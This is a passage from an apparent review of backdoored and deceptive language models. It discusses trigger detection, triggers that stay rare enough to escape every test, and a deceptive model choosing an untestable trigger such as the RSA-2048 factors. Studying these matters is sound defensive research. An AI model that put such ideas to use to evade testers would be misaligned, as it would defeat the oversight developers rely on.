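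Kaneko tested this on four chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. With an easily learned trigger, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as they received more examples. With a trigger based on a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. But the proof assumes the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part. An attacker can still keep the trigger out of every test by making it rare enough. When the training data is poisoned, the objection therefore remains strong against methods that must find the trigger, but is weaker against methods that can remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, which worked on some planted backdoors.

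The objection is weakest for triggers that arise by accident, because they are probably less precise than triggers an attacker designs. Red teaming and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues therefore work best on these triggers. If a single failure does little harm, the developer can also correct it after seeing it in use. But with billions of uses, some accidental failures will still get through. Some will also depend on something other than the wording of a prompt. Hubinger gives the example of a model that behaves well only because it hasn't thought its situation through, and would become deceptive with more time or information. Testers could miss this unless they varied how long the model reasons as well as what they ask it.

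A trigger that a model chose for itself would be the hardest case for adversarial training, because the model could deliberately pick a condition that testers couldn't produce. The factors of RSA-2048 would be a trigger of this kind. Nobody has them, so nobody could plant the trigger by showing the model examples.

However, the theorems apply less directly to such a model. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive models, but they note some differences. In their game, an attacker builds the backdoor after the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger and behavior would both have to come out of ordinary training. They consider it unlikely that training would produce the kind of obfuscation their proof uses, although a network could be hard to understand in less formal ways. Developers also have the full training history, which could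 help them find the trigger. In the proof, a defender who had the secret key the attacker started from could easily recognize the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues also doubt that defenses based on retraining would work here, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about methods that examine the mechanism, like the depth test for decision trees. LAT is a form of training that acts on the mechanism, so it falls between the two. But most experiments on language models have applied LAT to finished models, so Jermyn's advice to start early remains largely untested.
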